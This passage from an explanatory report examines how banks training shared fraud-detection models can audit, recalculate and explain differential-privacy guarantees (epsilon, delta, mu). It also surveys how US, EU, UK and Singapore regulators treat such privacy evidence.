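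Accuracy is probably a stronger reason. A slightly worse keyboard suggestion delays its user for a moment, and Google can run tests on millions of phones to check that typing hasn't become slower or less accurate. A missed fraud costs a bank or its customer money, and in the earlier example ε = 1 meant missing about 130 more frauds in every 1,000. The benefit of the noise is harder to measure, because the noise reduces the risk of an attack that may never happen.

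Banks can also rely on contracts to limit who can study a model. A fraud model might stay among a dozen institutions that have signed the same agreement, whereas Google sends its models to millions of phones and has no practical way to stop their owners from studying them. Banks have long accepted more exposure than this. *Fighting Fraud with Federated Learning* (2025) reports that the data company Jaywing brought major banks together in 2004 to share data on fraudulent applications. Banks that already share records this way may consider exchanging model updates through an isolated server a large enough improvement without noise.

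Despite such agreements, regulatory concerns and banks' own worries about privacy and competition still hold back the sharing of fraud data, according to S&P Global (2025). A customer-level ε could ease the worries about privacy but not those about competition, because it doesn't protect a bank's business secrets.

Google has also publicly committed to using differential privacy for every new Gboard language model that trains on user data, and it reports the results. Swift has not made a similar commitment in its announcements. Publishing ε would not make a bank easier to attack, since the guarantee already assumes that the attacker knows how much noise the bank added. But the bank would have to justify the number. An ε of 10 for one payment is hard to explain to a customer who has made 50, and a bank with no duty to disclose it may prefer to say only that it uses privacy-enhancing technologies.

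## Can a stated epsilon be checked?

A bank's ε comes from a proof and sets an upper limit on how much training can reveal. A tester can challenge that limit with a privacy audit, which attacks the model or its updates. A successful attack gives a lower limit, because training must have revealed at least as much as the attacker learned. If the lower limit is above the stated ε, the proof, the code or the settings contain a mistake. If it is below, the stated ε may be correct, or the attack may have been too weak to expose an error. A reviewer can also catch some mistakes without an attack by recalculating ε from the settings the bank reports.

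### Turning an attack into a lower limit

Suppose an attacker guesses whether one payment was in the training data. The false-positive rate (FPR) is how often the attacker guesses "in" when the payment was absent, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is how often the attacker guesses "out" when it was present.

The definition of differential privacy holds for every set of outputs, including the set that makes this attacker say "in". With the payment in the data, the output falls in that set with probability 1 − FNR. Without the payment, the probability is FPR. The definition therefore requires

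1 − FNR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

and solving for ε gives

ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − FNR) / FPR)

The outputs that make the attacker say "out" give the same formula with FPR and FNR swapped. An auditor uses whichever result is larger.

Suppose the attacker says "in" for 20% of the models trained on the payment and 1% of those trained without it. Then FNR is 0.80 and FPR is 0.01, and at δ = 0.00001 the formula gives ln(0.19999 / 0.01), or about 3.0. A bank that had claimed ε = 1 would be wrong, even though the attacker missed the payment four times out of five. An "in" answer is strong evidence because it is 20 times as common when the model was trained on the payment.

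### How much a small test can show

Those error rates are estimates from a limited number of trials, so some of the attacker's success may be luck. *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* (2026) describes the usual correction, in which the auditor replaces the success rate with a lower confidence limit and FPR with an upper one. Each limit is set at 97.5% confidence so that both hold at once with at least 95% confidence.

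The table applies this to the attacker above, and to a perfect attacker who never makes a mistake:

| Trials with the payment (and the same number without) | ε shown by the 20%/1% attacker | ε shown by a perfect attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.84 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| 100,000 | 2.9 | 10.2 |

An audit with 1,000 trials of each kind cannot disprove a claim of ε = 10, however strong the attack. Even a perfect attack would need about 81,000 trials of each kind. A small audit that reports "ε of at least 3" may therefore have run too few trials to show a higher value.

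### Planting records

An ordinary payment leaves little trace in a model, so auditors usually plant a canary, an artificial record that is easier to detect, such as a normal payment falsely labeled as fraud. In the classic design, the auditor trains many models with the canary and many without it, then checks which models have an unusually small error on it.

*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) shows that the classic audit design approaches the true ε if the auditor chooses the right canary and trains enough models. In practice this takes hundreds or thousands of training runs, and five banks would have to repeat their entire federated training for each one.

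Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, reduced this to a single run:

1. The auditor creates many canaries and tosses a coin for each one to decide whether it goes into the training data.
2. The bank trains the model once.
3. The auditor scores how strongly the model seems to have learned each canary. The auditor guesses "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and skips the rest.
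4. The auditor counts the correct guesses.

If training satisfies pure differential privacy, the chance that a guess is right is at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), a limit that randomised response reaches. At ε = 1 that is 73.1%. An auditor who gets 900 of 1,000 guesses right can conclude with 95% confidence that ε is at least 2.0. With 90 of 100 right, that lower bound falls to 1.6. If δ is small but not zero, the limit needs a correction.

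Steinke and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier with 50,000 training images, using 5,000 canaries. Their strongest auditor saw every training step and could choose the canaries' gradients freely.

| ε from the proof | ε shown by the audit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 3.5 |

Much of the gap between the audited and proved ε comes from the audit, since audits that use many training runs have come close to the proved values for DP-SGD. With this gap, a bank that claimed ε = 4 would pass this audit even if a bug made the true value 8, because the audit would show about 3.5.

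Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, narrowed the gap by keeping each canary's score instead of reducing it to a yes-or-no guess. Their method fits one bell curve to the included canaries' scores and another to the excluded canaries' scores, then calculates ε from the two curves. At a proved ε of 8, it gave about 6.7, compared with 3.3 for the method of Steinke and colleagues and 4.7 for a later one. Their method would probably catch the bug in the example. The result depends on the scores following bell curves, which Agrawal and colleagues support with a proof for a simplified model of DP-SGD.

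An auditor can also exaggerate a result by trying several thresholds and reporting the best. Steinke and colleagues chose their number of guesses this way, and they acknowledge that it weakens their 95% confidence. The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of trials and measure the error rates on another.

### What a single run cannot reveal

Keinan and colleagues identify three reasons why one-run audits can miss the true ε, however clever the attacker:

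- **The leak affects only a few records.** A program that publishes one random customer's file is a serious breach, but it tells the auditor nothing about the other canaries. The auditor's guesses across many canaries are barely better than chance.
- **The leak happens only rarely.** A program that occasionally prints the whole customer file will probably behave well during the one run that the auditor sees.
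- **The canaries hide each other.** Training adds many gradients together, so the traces of different canaries overlap. The definition assumes an observer who knows every other record, but a one-run auditor doesn't know which other canaries are in the data.

The first two programs appeared earlier as reasons to keep δ small. An audit is a poor way to detect them, so the auditor has to read the code. For DP-SGD, the third reason matters most.

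A bank could run a one-run audit without its partners, since in DP-SGD each bank's guarantee covers its own payments. But planting canaries can harm the model. In the image test, accuracy at ε = 8 fell from 78% to 76%. A bank with 1,000 real frauds that created 1,000 canaries with false fraud labels would train on about 500 fake frauds. It could instead audit a separate training run with the same code and settings, then deploy a model trained without canaries.

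### Planting whole participants in a federation

The planted data must match the unit of privacy. An auditor has to plant a customer with a full set of payments to test a customer-level guarantee, and a whole participant to test a participant-level guarantee.

In *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning*, Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023) planted 1,000 fake participants in one federated run. Each fake participant sends its own random update, scaled to the clipping norm, and repeats it every time it takes part. In a model with millions of parameters, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so even a slight alignment between the finished model and the fake updates suggests that the model has retained information about them. The degree of alignment gives an estimate of ε.

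They trained a model with 4.1 million parameters to predict the next word in posts by 341,000 Stack Overflow users. Each user took part in one round.

| ε from the proof | Estimate from every round | 95% lower limit from every round | Estimate from the final model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 382 | 6.2 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 89 | 5.1 | 1.18 |
| 30 | 2.7 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

The estimate of 382 is higher than the proved limit of 300, so these figures are approximations, and Andrew and colleagues stress that they are not formal bounds. The lower limit is more rigorous, but with 1,000 fake participants it cannot exceed 6.24, even if the attack never fails.

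The low figures in the last column would do little to reassure a bank worried about its partners, because every bank sees the shared model after each round. They are more relevant to a vendor who receives only the finished model. A group of five banks is also too small to hide 1,000 fake ones, but Andrew and colleagues note that the method can be adapted to test DP-SGD's guarantee for single records. The method is less precise for small models. In simulations with 10,000 parameters and a true ε of 1, its estimates averaged 0.98 with a standard deviation of 0.41.

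Attacks that use only realistic data usually reveal much less leakage than the proof allows. Maddock, Sablayrolles and Stock (2022), in *CANIFE*, designed canary records for federated training and measured an ε per round four to five times lower than the proved one. Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026), in *Canaries in the Bank*, studied a federated system in which users' devices vote on which artificial texts resemble their own ("bank" here means a bank of texts). The proved ε was 1.695. Attacks with natural text gave an ε of at most 0.68, and attacks with planted users whose records were random strings gave 1.11. A customer with ordinary payments may be safer than ε suggests, but one with very unusual payments is more like the planted users.

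Some audits need no planted records. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) uses records known to have been in or out of a model's training data to estimate leakage after the model's release. A bank could use this on a model it already runs. The two groups may differ for other reasons, for example because the excluded payments are more recent, so the method has to correct for such differences.

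### Bugs that code tests have found

In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations. Their tool runs the same code on two datasets that differ in one record, with identical random numbers, and looks for differences that the noise does not cover. The datasets can be artificial, so an outsider could test a bank's code this way without seeing customer data.

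One library added noise to the same column twice but counted the ε of only one of the two steps. Another built its list of possible labels from the data, so if a bank had a single case of some fraud type, the presence of that label in the model would reveal the case.

Opacus, the library that Roth and colleagues used, had a subtler fault. DP-SGD divides each noisy sum by the planned batch size, which Opacus calculates from the number of records. That number is itself confidential if the guarantee covers adding or removing a record. Cebere and colleagues regard using it this way as a violation for small datasets.

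Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, examined the same division, which the usual proofs leave out. They audited four DP-SGD implementations on small datasets and found that all four leaked more than the standard guarantee allows. The leak grew with the number of parameters. They also found that version 1.5 of Opacus rounds the planned batch size down to a whole number, which can weaken the guarantee even for large datasets.

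In the worked run of 200,000 payments, a sampling rate of 0.00032 gives a planned batch size of exactly 64. With one payment fewer it is 63.99968, which rounds down to 63. Dividing by 63 instead of 64 makes every noisy gradient, including its noise, 1.6% larger. In a model with 4,000 parameters, an observer can estimate the size of the noise to within about 1.1% from a single step, and far more precisely from thousands. Someone who saw every step could therefore tell whether the payment was there, whatever ε the accountant had reported. The server in a federation sees only one update for every 3,125 steps, which makes this harder. A bank can avoid the problem by always dividing by 64, because dividing by a fixed public number reveals nothing.

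### Recalculating epsilon from the paperwork

A reviewer who knows σ, the sampling rate, the number of rounds or steps, δ and the unit of privacy can often recalculate ε in a few minutes. An earlier example was Nayak's simulation of 20 institutions, where the formula gave an ε of about 9 but the server could learn as much about an institution as an ε of about 900 allows. The settings were σ = 0.20, 60 rounds and δ = 0.00001, and the formula is

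ε ≈ (q/σ) × √(2T ln(1/δ))

with q = 1/20 and T = 60. This comes to 0.25 × 37.2, or about 9.3.

Because every institution took part in every round, q should be 1, and the server sees 60 noisy updates from each one. By the rule for repeated releases,

μ = √60 / 0.20 = 38.7

and Balle and Wang's formula turns this into an ε of about 914. Nayak's paper does not contain this figure, which follows from its published settings.

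Removing q from Nayak's formula gives 186, which is too low because the formula omits a term that dominates when the noise is this weak. Selecting institutions at random with q = 1/20 would not have produced 9.3 either, because an institution would join about three of the 60 rounds, and each would add about 9.5 to its privacy loss on average.

Nayak calls the formula a guide for interpretation only and recommends a proper numerical accountant for real systems. But a bank that copied the formula into its documentation would claim an ε about 100 times too small. A reader can find the mismatch without running any code by comparing the formula for ε with the training loop. The same kind of check gave the ε of about 1,470 for Fed-RD.

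### What a failed attack leaves open

An audit that finds no violation does not prove that the stated ε holds. The attacker may have chosen the wrong canary, seen too little of the training or run too few trials, and a better attack may appear later. DPxFin's reconstruction test is even weaker evidence, because its success rate does not convert into a value of ε.

A bank could make an audit look good without changing the proved guarantee. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* adds a filter that removes records resembling planted canaries during training. A wide range of audits then measured an ε near zero, although the proved ε was unchanged. Either the filtered training is more private than the proof can show, or current audits miss some leakage. Real frauds can also look like outliers, so a bank using such a filter would need to check that it wasn't discarding them.

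An audit result also applies only to the settings tested. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), training runs with the same ε and δ can leak noticeably different amounts if their batch sizes, learning rates or numbers of steps differ. A bank that changes these settings should repeat the audit even if the calculated ε stays the same.

One method in *PrivacyGuard* (2025), an auditing toolkit, reports the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for leakage, at the threshold where that upper end is highest. This is a cautious estimate, but only the lower end could show that a bank's claim is false.

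### What a bank could give an outside auditor

An auditor needs enough material to recalculate ε and to judge whether the code matches the calculation:

| Evidence | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Training code, with the exact version of each library | Check that clipping covers every record and that the divisor is fixed, and look up known bugs |
| Sampling method and a log of batch sizes | Tell random sampling from shuffling |
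| Accountant log: σ, q, steps, δ, unit of privacy, and whether neighbouring datasets add or replace a record | Recalculate ε, including the loss from tuning runs |
| Audit result: type of canary, what the attacker could see, number of trials, errors of each kind, and how the threshold was chosen | Recalculate the lower limit and work out how large an error the audit could have caught |

The batch-size log is a quick way to check whether the code samples records at random. If it does, and the planned batch size is 64, most batches contain between 48 and 80 records. If every batch has exactly 64, the code is probably shuffling instead, unless it fills small batches with dummy records.

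The bank should not give the auditor the random seeds from the real training run, because anyone who has them can regenerate the noise and subtract it. The auditor can instead test the noise generator on artificial data.

In a federation, each bank would need its own file. If the banks split the noise among themselves under secure aggregation, one bank's ε also depends on whether the others added their shares, so the auditor would need all the files. A zero-knowledge proof lets a bank prove cryptographically that it ran the program it declared, without revealing its data. But as Cebere and colleagues point out, such a proof cannot show that the ε claimed for that program is correct.

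## What do regulators accept as evidence of privacy?

None of the main guidance in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom uses a particular value of ε as the test of privacy. NIST explains how to judge a claimed ε but does not set a required value. European data protection authorities ask how likely it is that someone could identify a person, and US bank supervisors ask mainly whether a model works. A bank therefore has to show how its ε affects both the risk of identification and the model's performance.

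### NIST's guidelines for judging a claim

NIST published the final version of Near and Darais's 2023 draft guidelines in March 2025 as Special Publication 800-226. Banks are not legally required to follow them. NIST wrote them for organisations that have to judge privacy claims, such as a software vendor's promise that nobody can be re-identified. In the draft, Near and Darais called them a first step towards standards that could later be used to certify systems.

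The guidelines arrange the conditions for a meaningful guarantee as a pyramid, with ε and δ at the top and each layer depending on those below it. Captain Compliance's *Understanding NIST SP 800-226* lists the layers. The right-hand column below adds an example of what could go wrong in a shared fraud model.

| Layer, from the top | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Privacy parameters | A bank quotes ε = 1 and leaves out δ |
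| Unit of privacy | ε covers one payment, but the customer made 50 |
| Algorithm | The code shuffles records while the accountant assumes random sampling |
| Utility | The model misses too many frauds to be worth using |
| Bias | Errors rise most for small groups of customers |
| Trust model | The guarantee assumes an honest server, but its operator studies each bank's exact updates |
| Security | A thief copies a bank's payment records |
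| Data collection | A bank gathers more about its customers than the model needs |

A flaw in the underlying system can make a correctly calculated ε worthless. Near and Darais warn that a breach of the raw data will "completely nullify" the guarantee for that dataset. Federated learning avoids one central store of payments, but if five banks take part, each still has its own store that could be breached.

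In a 2023 talk, Near and Darais named four hazards: misjudging ε, bugs in the code, noise that hurts small groups most, and attackers who break into the server. They gave ε ≤ 1 as the traditional rule of thumb. Only the least accurate of Roth and colleagues' three private models would meet it. NIST did not make the rule a requirement. When it released its final guidelines, co-author Gary Howarth said there was "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness", and that organisations must decide each time they use the technique.

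The draft also warns against directly comparing two guarantees with the same ε if their δ or their units of privacy differ. It accepts a δ of 0.00001 in most cases with Gaussian noise.

The draft is less helpful to banks in a federation that must decide who should add the noise. It covers central and local noise but lists secure computation under "future directions", although five banks would need that or something similar to jointly add a single amount of noise.

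### When is a trained model anonymous?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous data. If a shared fraud model counts as anonymous, the banks can give it to a vendor without treating it as customer data. They still need a legal basis for training it on payment data and for using it to score customers.

Information is anonymous if it does not relate to a person, or if nobody could identify that person by means they are reasonably likely to use. The chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it doesn't have to be zero.

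The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the national authorities issue common guidance, applied this test to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. The likelihood must be insignificant both that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set and that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, even by accident. The authorities judge each model separately. The Opinion lists differential privacy among the measures that can reduce the risk, but sets no value of ε. It also lists resistance to attacks such as membership inference among the things to test.

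In July 2026 the board published a draft on anonymous data in general, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) gives 30 October 2026 as the end of the public consultation. The draft has three criteria:

- **No Record Isolation.** The data contain no combination of values that is unique to one person.
- **No Linkage.** Nobody can match a record with other data about the same person.
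- **No Inference.** Nobody can use the data to reach a conclusion about a particular person that could affect them and that goes beyond what is true of people in general.

Data that meet all three criteria are safely anonymous, and data that fail any of them need further analysis. The inference criterion matters most for a trained model, which normally has no table of customers to isolate or match.

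### A test that resembles differential privacy

The EDPB suggests that an organisation test whether an inference about someone depends on that person's own data by producing the output twice, once from the full dataset and once with that person's data removed. If the inference works equally well both times, it came from what the data show about people in general.

In another example, a bank learns from old loans that borrowers with certain attributes tend to default, and concludes that a new applicant is a high risk. The EDPB doesn't consider this inference a privacy failure of the loan data, because the applicant was never in the data. Differential privacy treats the smoking study the same way.

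The comparison uses the same pair of datasets as differential privacy, which limits the difference for every person and every possible output. The EDPB adds that an inference should count only if it changes the observer's belief significantly, and ε limits that change. Under the ceilings given earlier, a 1% suspicion that John Smith was in the data can rise to only 2.7% at ε = 1, which a regulator might well call insignificant. At ε = 10 it can rise to 99.6%, so a guarantee at that level does little to support a claim of anonymity.

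The EDPB defines a record as all the values known to relate to the same individual, and it compares results with and without all of those values. An ε for one payment covers only the removal of that payment, which is a different comparison. If a customer has accounts at three of the banks training a shared model, the EDPB's comparison would have to remove the customer's data at all three.

Under the draft, a dataset is also anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for every person in it, and an attack can succeed by identifying just one. An average attack success rate is therefore weak evidence, because a model could protect typical customers well and still expose an unusual one. A differential privacy guarantee applies to every customer, including unusual ones.

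The EDPB discounts some lucky guesses. In one example, an attack doesn't count because the attacker infers the salaries of a company's employees but gets only one right and cannot tell which. TabLeak's attacker, by contrast, can judge which reconstructed values to trust by checking where repeated runs agree. The attacker would still have to connect those values to a particular person.

### Who is looking, and what a contract is worth

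The same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The law firm Sidley's summary, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), traces this approach to *EDPS v SRB*, a 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had given a consultancy coded comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. The court accepted that the recipient's ability to identify people matters, but held that the SRB still had to tell the shareholders and creditors who would receive their comments.

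Applied to a federation, the EDPB's reading gives different answers for different observers:

- **The server's operator.** If the operator acts on the banks' instructions, the EDPB judges the updates from the banks' point of view. Updates that are personal data for the banks are then personal data for the operator, even if it could not identify anyone itself.
- **A vendor that uses the finished model for its own purposes.** The vendor's own means of identifying people decide the matter, unless it is likely to pass the model to someone with better ones.
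- **Another bank.** It may have accounts for the same people, which gives it much more information to work with.

The drug-discovery project described earlier accepted some remaining risk because contracts bound its members. The EDPB's draft makes that argument harder for banks in the EU. The EDPB can treat a means of identification as unlikely to be used if the law effectively prohibits it, but a contract does not count as a legal prohibition and should only complement technical measures. The EDPB also warns against assuming that nobody has a motive to identify people, and lists rogue employees and cybercriminals among the possible attackers.

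An assessment can also become outdated. The EDPB expects AI agents to make re-identification quicker and cheaper, and recommends repeating the assessment periodically. This is a reason to prefer a differential privacy guarantee, which also holds against future attacks, to an assessment based on attacks that have failed.

A bank cannot simply copy settings that regulators have accepted elsewhere. In a letter about plans to anonymise Google search data for rival search engines, Talus (2026), who chairs the EDPB, warned that the proposed measures might not be enough in other circumstances. The draft guidelines ask organisations to document how they anonymised their data and tested the result, and not to call data "anonymous" while people can still be identified.

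### Guidance on federated learning and privacy technology

*TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes federated learning as a promising approach that reduces privacy risks because the raw data stay at their source. The EDPS supervises the EU's own institutions, so commercial banks answer to other authorities. Keeping the raw data at their source does not settle the privacy question under the EDPB's draft, because aggregate data may relate to a person whenever some technique can extract information about that person. Gradient inversion can extract such information from some model updates.

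The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies in 2023. The ICO accepts that differential privacy can produce anonymous output if either a central party or each participant adds enough noise, but it gives no universal ε for how much is enough. It also warns that federated learning can expose training data indirectly and suggests combining it with other protections.

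Singapore relies more on trials. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority has run a sandbox since 2022 in which companies test privacy technologies with support from regulators. In 2024, the country's central bank also opened a platform on which six large banks can share details of customers who show several warning signs of financial crime. A bank in Singapore may therefore be able to lawfully share some records directly, as well as test a federated model in the sandbox.

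### US model-risk guidance and the cost of noise

US bank supervisors judge the model's performance. Their guidance on how banks should test and document models was long a 2011 letter, SR 11-7. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which also supersedes a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering work. The new guidance covers AI models other than generative and agentic ones, so it would apply to a shared fraud model.

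The new guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models.

The guidance defines model risk by its financial consequences, so privacy noise matters to a validator mainly because it reduces accuracy. In outcomes analysis, as the guidance calls it, a bank compares the model's output with what happened. If the errors exceed thresholds the bank has set, it may need to adjust or rebuild the model. In the earlier illustration based on Roth and colleagues' scores, a bank with a threshold of 150 missed frauds would have to reject the run with the best privacy guarantee, which missed 209. Models used to meet regulatory requirements, such as those that detect money laundering, generally count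 as riskier and warrant closer scrutiny.

Validators often compare a model with alternatives. The obvious alternative to a private model is the same model trained without noise, but the banks cannot train that together without exchanging noise-free updates. They could instead compare the private model with models each bank trains alone, or use synthetic payments to measure how much accuracy the noise removes, though fraud may be unrealistically easy to detect in synthetic data.

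A shared model also raises some of the same problems as a vendor's product. The Federal Reserve notes that vendors may withhold code, data or methods, but it still expects banks to understand the design and performance of what they buy. A bank in a federation cannot inspect its partners' payment data. Its validators would at least want to know how much noise each partner added, since that affects the shared model's accuracy.

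The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that the agencies plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI, so more guidance may follow. The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

### Sharing fraud information directly

One argument for federated learning is that banks aren't allowed to show each other their customers' records. This restriction is now less of an obstacle in the United States when banks suspect fraud. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act shields financial institutions from liability when they share information about possible money laundering or terrorism. Many hesitated to use it for fraud, but on 12 June 2026 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the U.S. Treasury, issued guidance confirming that they may.

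In July, the OCC and FDIC encouraged banks to heed guidance on sharing fraud-related information under Section 314(b), according to *OCC, FDIC encourage banks to share data on fraud* (Sanneh, 2026). The Federal Reserve pointed the banks it supervises to the same guidance and stressed that sharing is voluntary (*Guidance Clarifying Fraud-Related Information Sharing Under Section 314(b)*, 2026).

A suspicion of fraud is enough to justify sharing information. McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026) explains that registered institutions can exchange personal details, surveillance footage and monitoring alerts, even while the activity is still going on. The suspect does not have to be the recipient's customer. According to Sidley's *Beyond AML*, a bank can also add the fraud indicators it receives to its own monitoring before the fraud reaches it.

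The guidance does not change existing law (Morrison Foerster, *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud*). Pape (2026), in *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*, reports that the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, wants Congress to write the protection into law. In K2 Integrity's summary, Himamauli Das thinks the guidance still leaves banks with "fewer reasons not to participate".

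Sharing fraudulent payments directly could give banks much of the gain that federated learning achieved in Roth and colleagues' simulation, because most of that gain came from types of fraud that a bank had never seen. If the five banks sent each other their roughly 5,500 fraudulent payments, each could train on all of them together with its own legitimate payments. Every bank would then have examples of every type of fraud, without anyone sending model updates or adding noise to them. Roth and colleagues did not test this arrangement, so its accuracy is unknown. A bank would also need to check that the law allows it to train models on the payments it receives.

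Direct sharing would help most with types of fraud that have only a few known examples, where noise does the most harm. A bank that suspects a new scam can send its partners the few payments it has seen.

Section 314(b) protects the sharing of information about suspected crime, so it probably does not let five banks pool a million ordinary payments. A fraud model needs ordinary payments to avoid false alarms, and other banks' payments may include legitimate habits that are rare among a bank's own customers. Section 314(b) does not help with credit models either, since a borrower who falls behind is not a suspected criminal. Federated learning is still useful for both kinds of model, and most of the customers whom the noise then protects are not suspected of anything. If a bank has already sent a payment to its partners with the customer's name, noise cannot hide that payment from them, but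 it still limits what a vendor or thief can learn from the model.

US banks must keep suspicious activity reports secret, which gives them another reason to consider adding noise. Even when a bank shares information under section 314(b), it may not reveal that a report exists, except to institutions that file it jointly. If a model is trained only on reported accounts, membership inference could reveal that an account was reported. A differential privacy guarantee for each account would limit this risk, but the prohibition has no numerical threshold, so a bank could not point to an ε that satisfies it.

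The legal protection is also limited across borders. According to McDermott, it covers a foreign recipient only if that institution is itself subject to US anti-money-laundering requirements. Other US and foreign privacy laws still apply. An international group like the one in Swift's trials therefore has a stronger case for federated learning than American banks that want to warn each other about the same fraudsters.

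## How can epsilon and delta be chosen and explained to a regulator?

A regulator who reads "ε = 4.38, δ = 0.00001" will want to know how often an attack could succeed. Under that guarantee alone, an attacker could correctly guess whether a record was used up to 98.8% of the time. But if the pair describes one Gaussian release at σ = 1, as in the earlier table, the best possible attacker is right only 69.1% of the time.

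### Where the two figures come from

Both figures refer to a test in which a coin toss decides whether a customer's record goes into the data. The attacker sees the output, knows every other record, and guesses "in" or "out". Let A be the share of "in" guesses when the record is present minus the share when it is absent. The attacker guesses correctly (1 + A)/2 of the time.

The definition of differential privacy limits how common the guess "in" can be when the record is present, and how common "out" can be when it is absent. Adding the two inequalities and solving for A gives the limit that Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy*, use as their starting point:

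A ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

At ε = 4.38, e^ε is 79.8, so A can be as high as 78.8/80.8, or 0.975, and the attacker can be right 98.8% of the time.

In the Gaussian release, the true count is 41 with customer X and 40 without. The best strategy is to guess that X is in the data whenever the published number is above 40.5. The guess is right unless the noise moves the number past 40.5, which is half a standard deviation from either true count, so the chance of a right guess is Φ(0.5), or 69.1%.

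The two figures differ because a bound based only on ε and δ has to hold for every procedure that satisfies them. One such procedure is randomised response at ε = 4.38, which reports the true answer 98.8% of the time. Gaussian noise produces evidence as strong as that report only in very rare outputs.

The table repeats the calculation for other single Gaussian releases. The last two columns give the share of present records that an attacker can correctly identify while wrongly saying "in" for only 1% of absent records.

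| ε at δ = 0.00001 | Accuracy the pair allows | Best accuracy against Gaussian noise | Records caught, as the pair allows | Records caught, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 55.3% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 59.9% | 7.4% | 3.4% |
| 4.38 | 98.8% | 69.1% | 80% | 9.2% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 84.1% | Over 99.99% | 37% |

A loose claim is also harder to disprove. Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 independent trials and guesses right in 750. That result would refute a claim of Gaussian noise at σ = 1 but is consistent with (ε, δ) = (4.38, 0.00001).

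### Reporting μ instead of a pair

*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting a single number, μ, the same μ used earlier to account for training runs. A procedure has a guarantee of μ if detecting a record is at least as hard as telling whether one number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. For one Gaussian release, μ is 1/σ. The best accuracy in the coin-toss test is Φ(μ/2).

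For a training run, a bank would use a numerical accountant to compute the best attack at every false-positive rate, then find the smallest μ that never understates the attacker's success. It could also check the gap between the computed attack curve and the curve for μ. If the gap is below 0.01, μ overstates A by at most two percentage points, and Gomez and colleagues consider μ a practically complete description. In their tests, DP-SGD passed this check whenever σ was at least 2 and training lasted at least 400 steps. The worked run for a bank of 200,000 payments used σ = 1, so that bank would have to do the check.

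The strongest argument for μ is that it ranks guarantees correctly. A Gaussian release with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ protects people better than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, since μ is 1.26 for the first and 1.31 for the second. Comparing only the values of ε would suggest the opposite. Gomez and colleagues also analysed the algorithm that protected the 2020 US census and found μ = 2.70 under the privacy budget that the Census Bureau released in August 2022. At that μ, the best attacker would guess right about 91% of the time. This is weak protection, but a single (ε, δ) pair at δ = 10⁻⁵ for the same algorithm would not rule out near certainty.

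Gomez and colleagues calculate μ as an upper bound on the privacy loss, which answers the objection from some researchers that μ is only an approximation. That objection does apply to the formula by Bu and colleagues, which can understate the loss. Others object that the gap between the bound and the actual loss is a second parameter, so μ is no simpler than a pair. However, μ is valid whatever the size of the gap, while ε means little without δ.

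A more serious limitation is that μ doesn't suit every procedure. A program that occasionally prints the whole customer file has no finite μ. Randomised response at ε = 1 has μ = 1.23, the same as a Gaussian release with ε of about 5.6 at δ = 0.00001, but that μ greatly overstates what a cautious attacker can do. A system like Starlit, which protects account flags by randomised response, should therefore keep reporting ε.

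Regulators also have no established scale for μ. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, suggest converting a pure ε to μ by dividing it by 5, or by 3 if rare events can be ignored. Dividing by 5 turns the traditional limit of ε = 1 into μ = 0.2. The worked run, at μ = 0.23, would slightly exceed that limit, even though its ε of 0.86 at δ = 0.00001 appears to comply with the traditional one.

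Kulynych is an author of all three papers, so the case for μ comes largely from one group. The mathematics is easy to check, but the papers don't test whether a supervisor understands μ better than ε. A bank doesn't have to choose between μ and ε. It can publish μ, the usual (ε, δ) pair and a few more points on the curve, since one accountant run produces them all.

### Explaining ε to people who are not specialists

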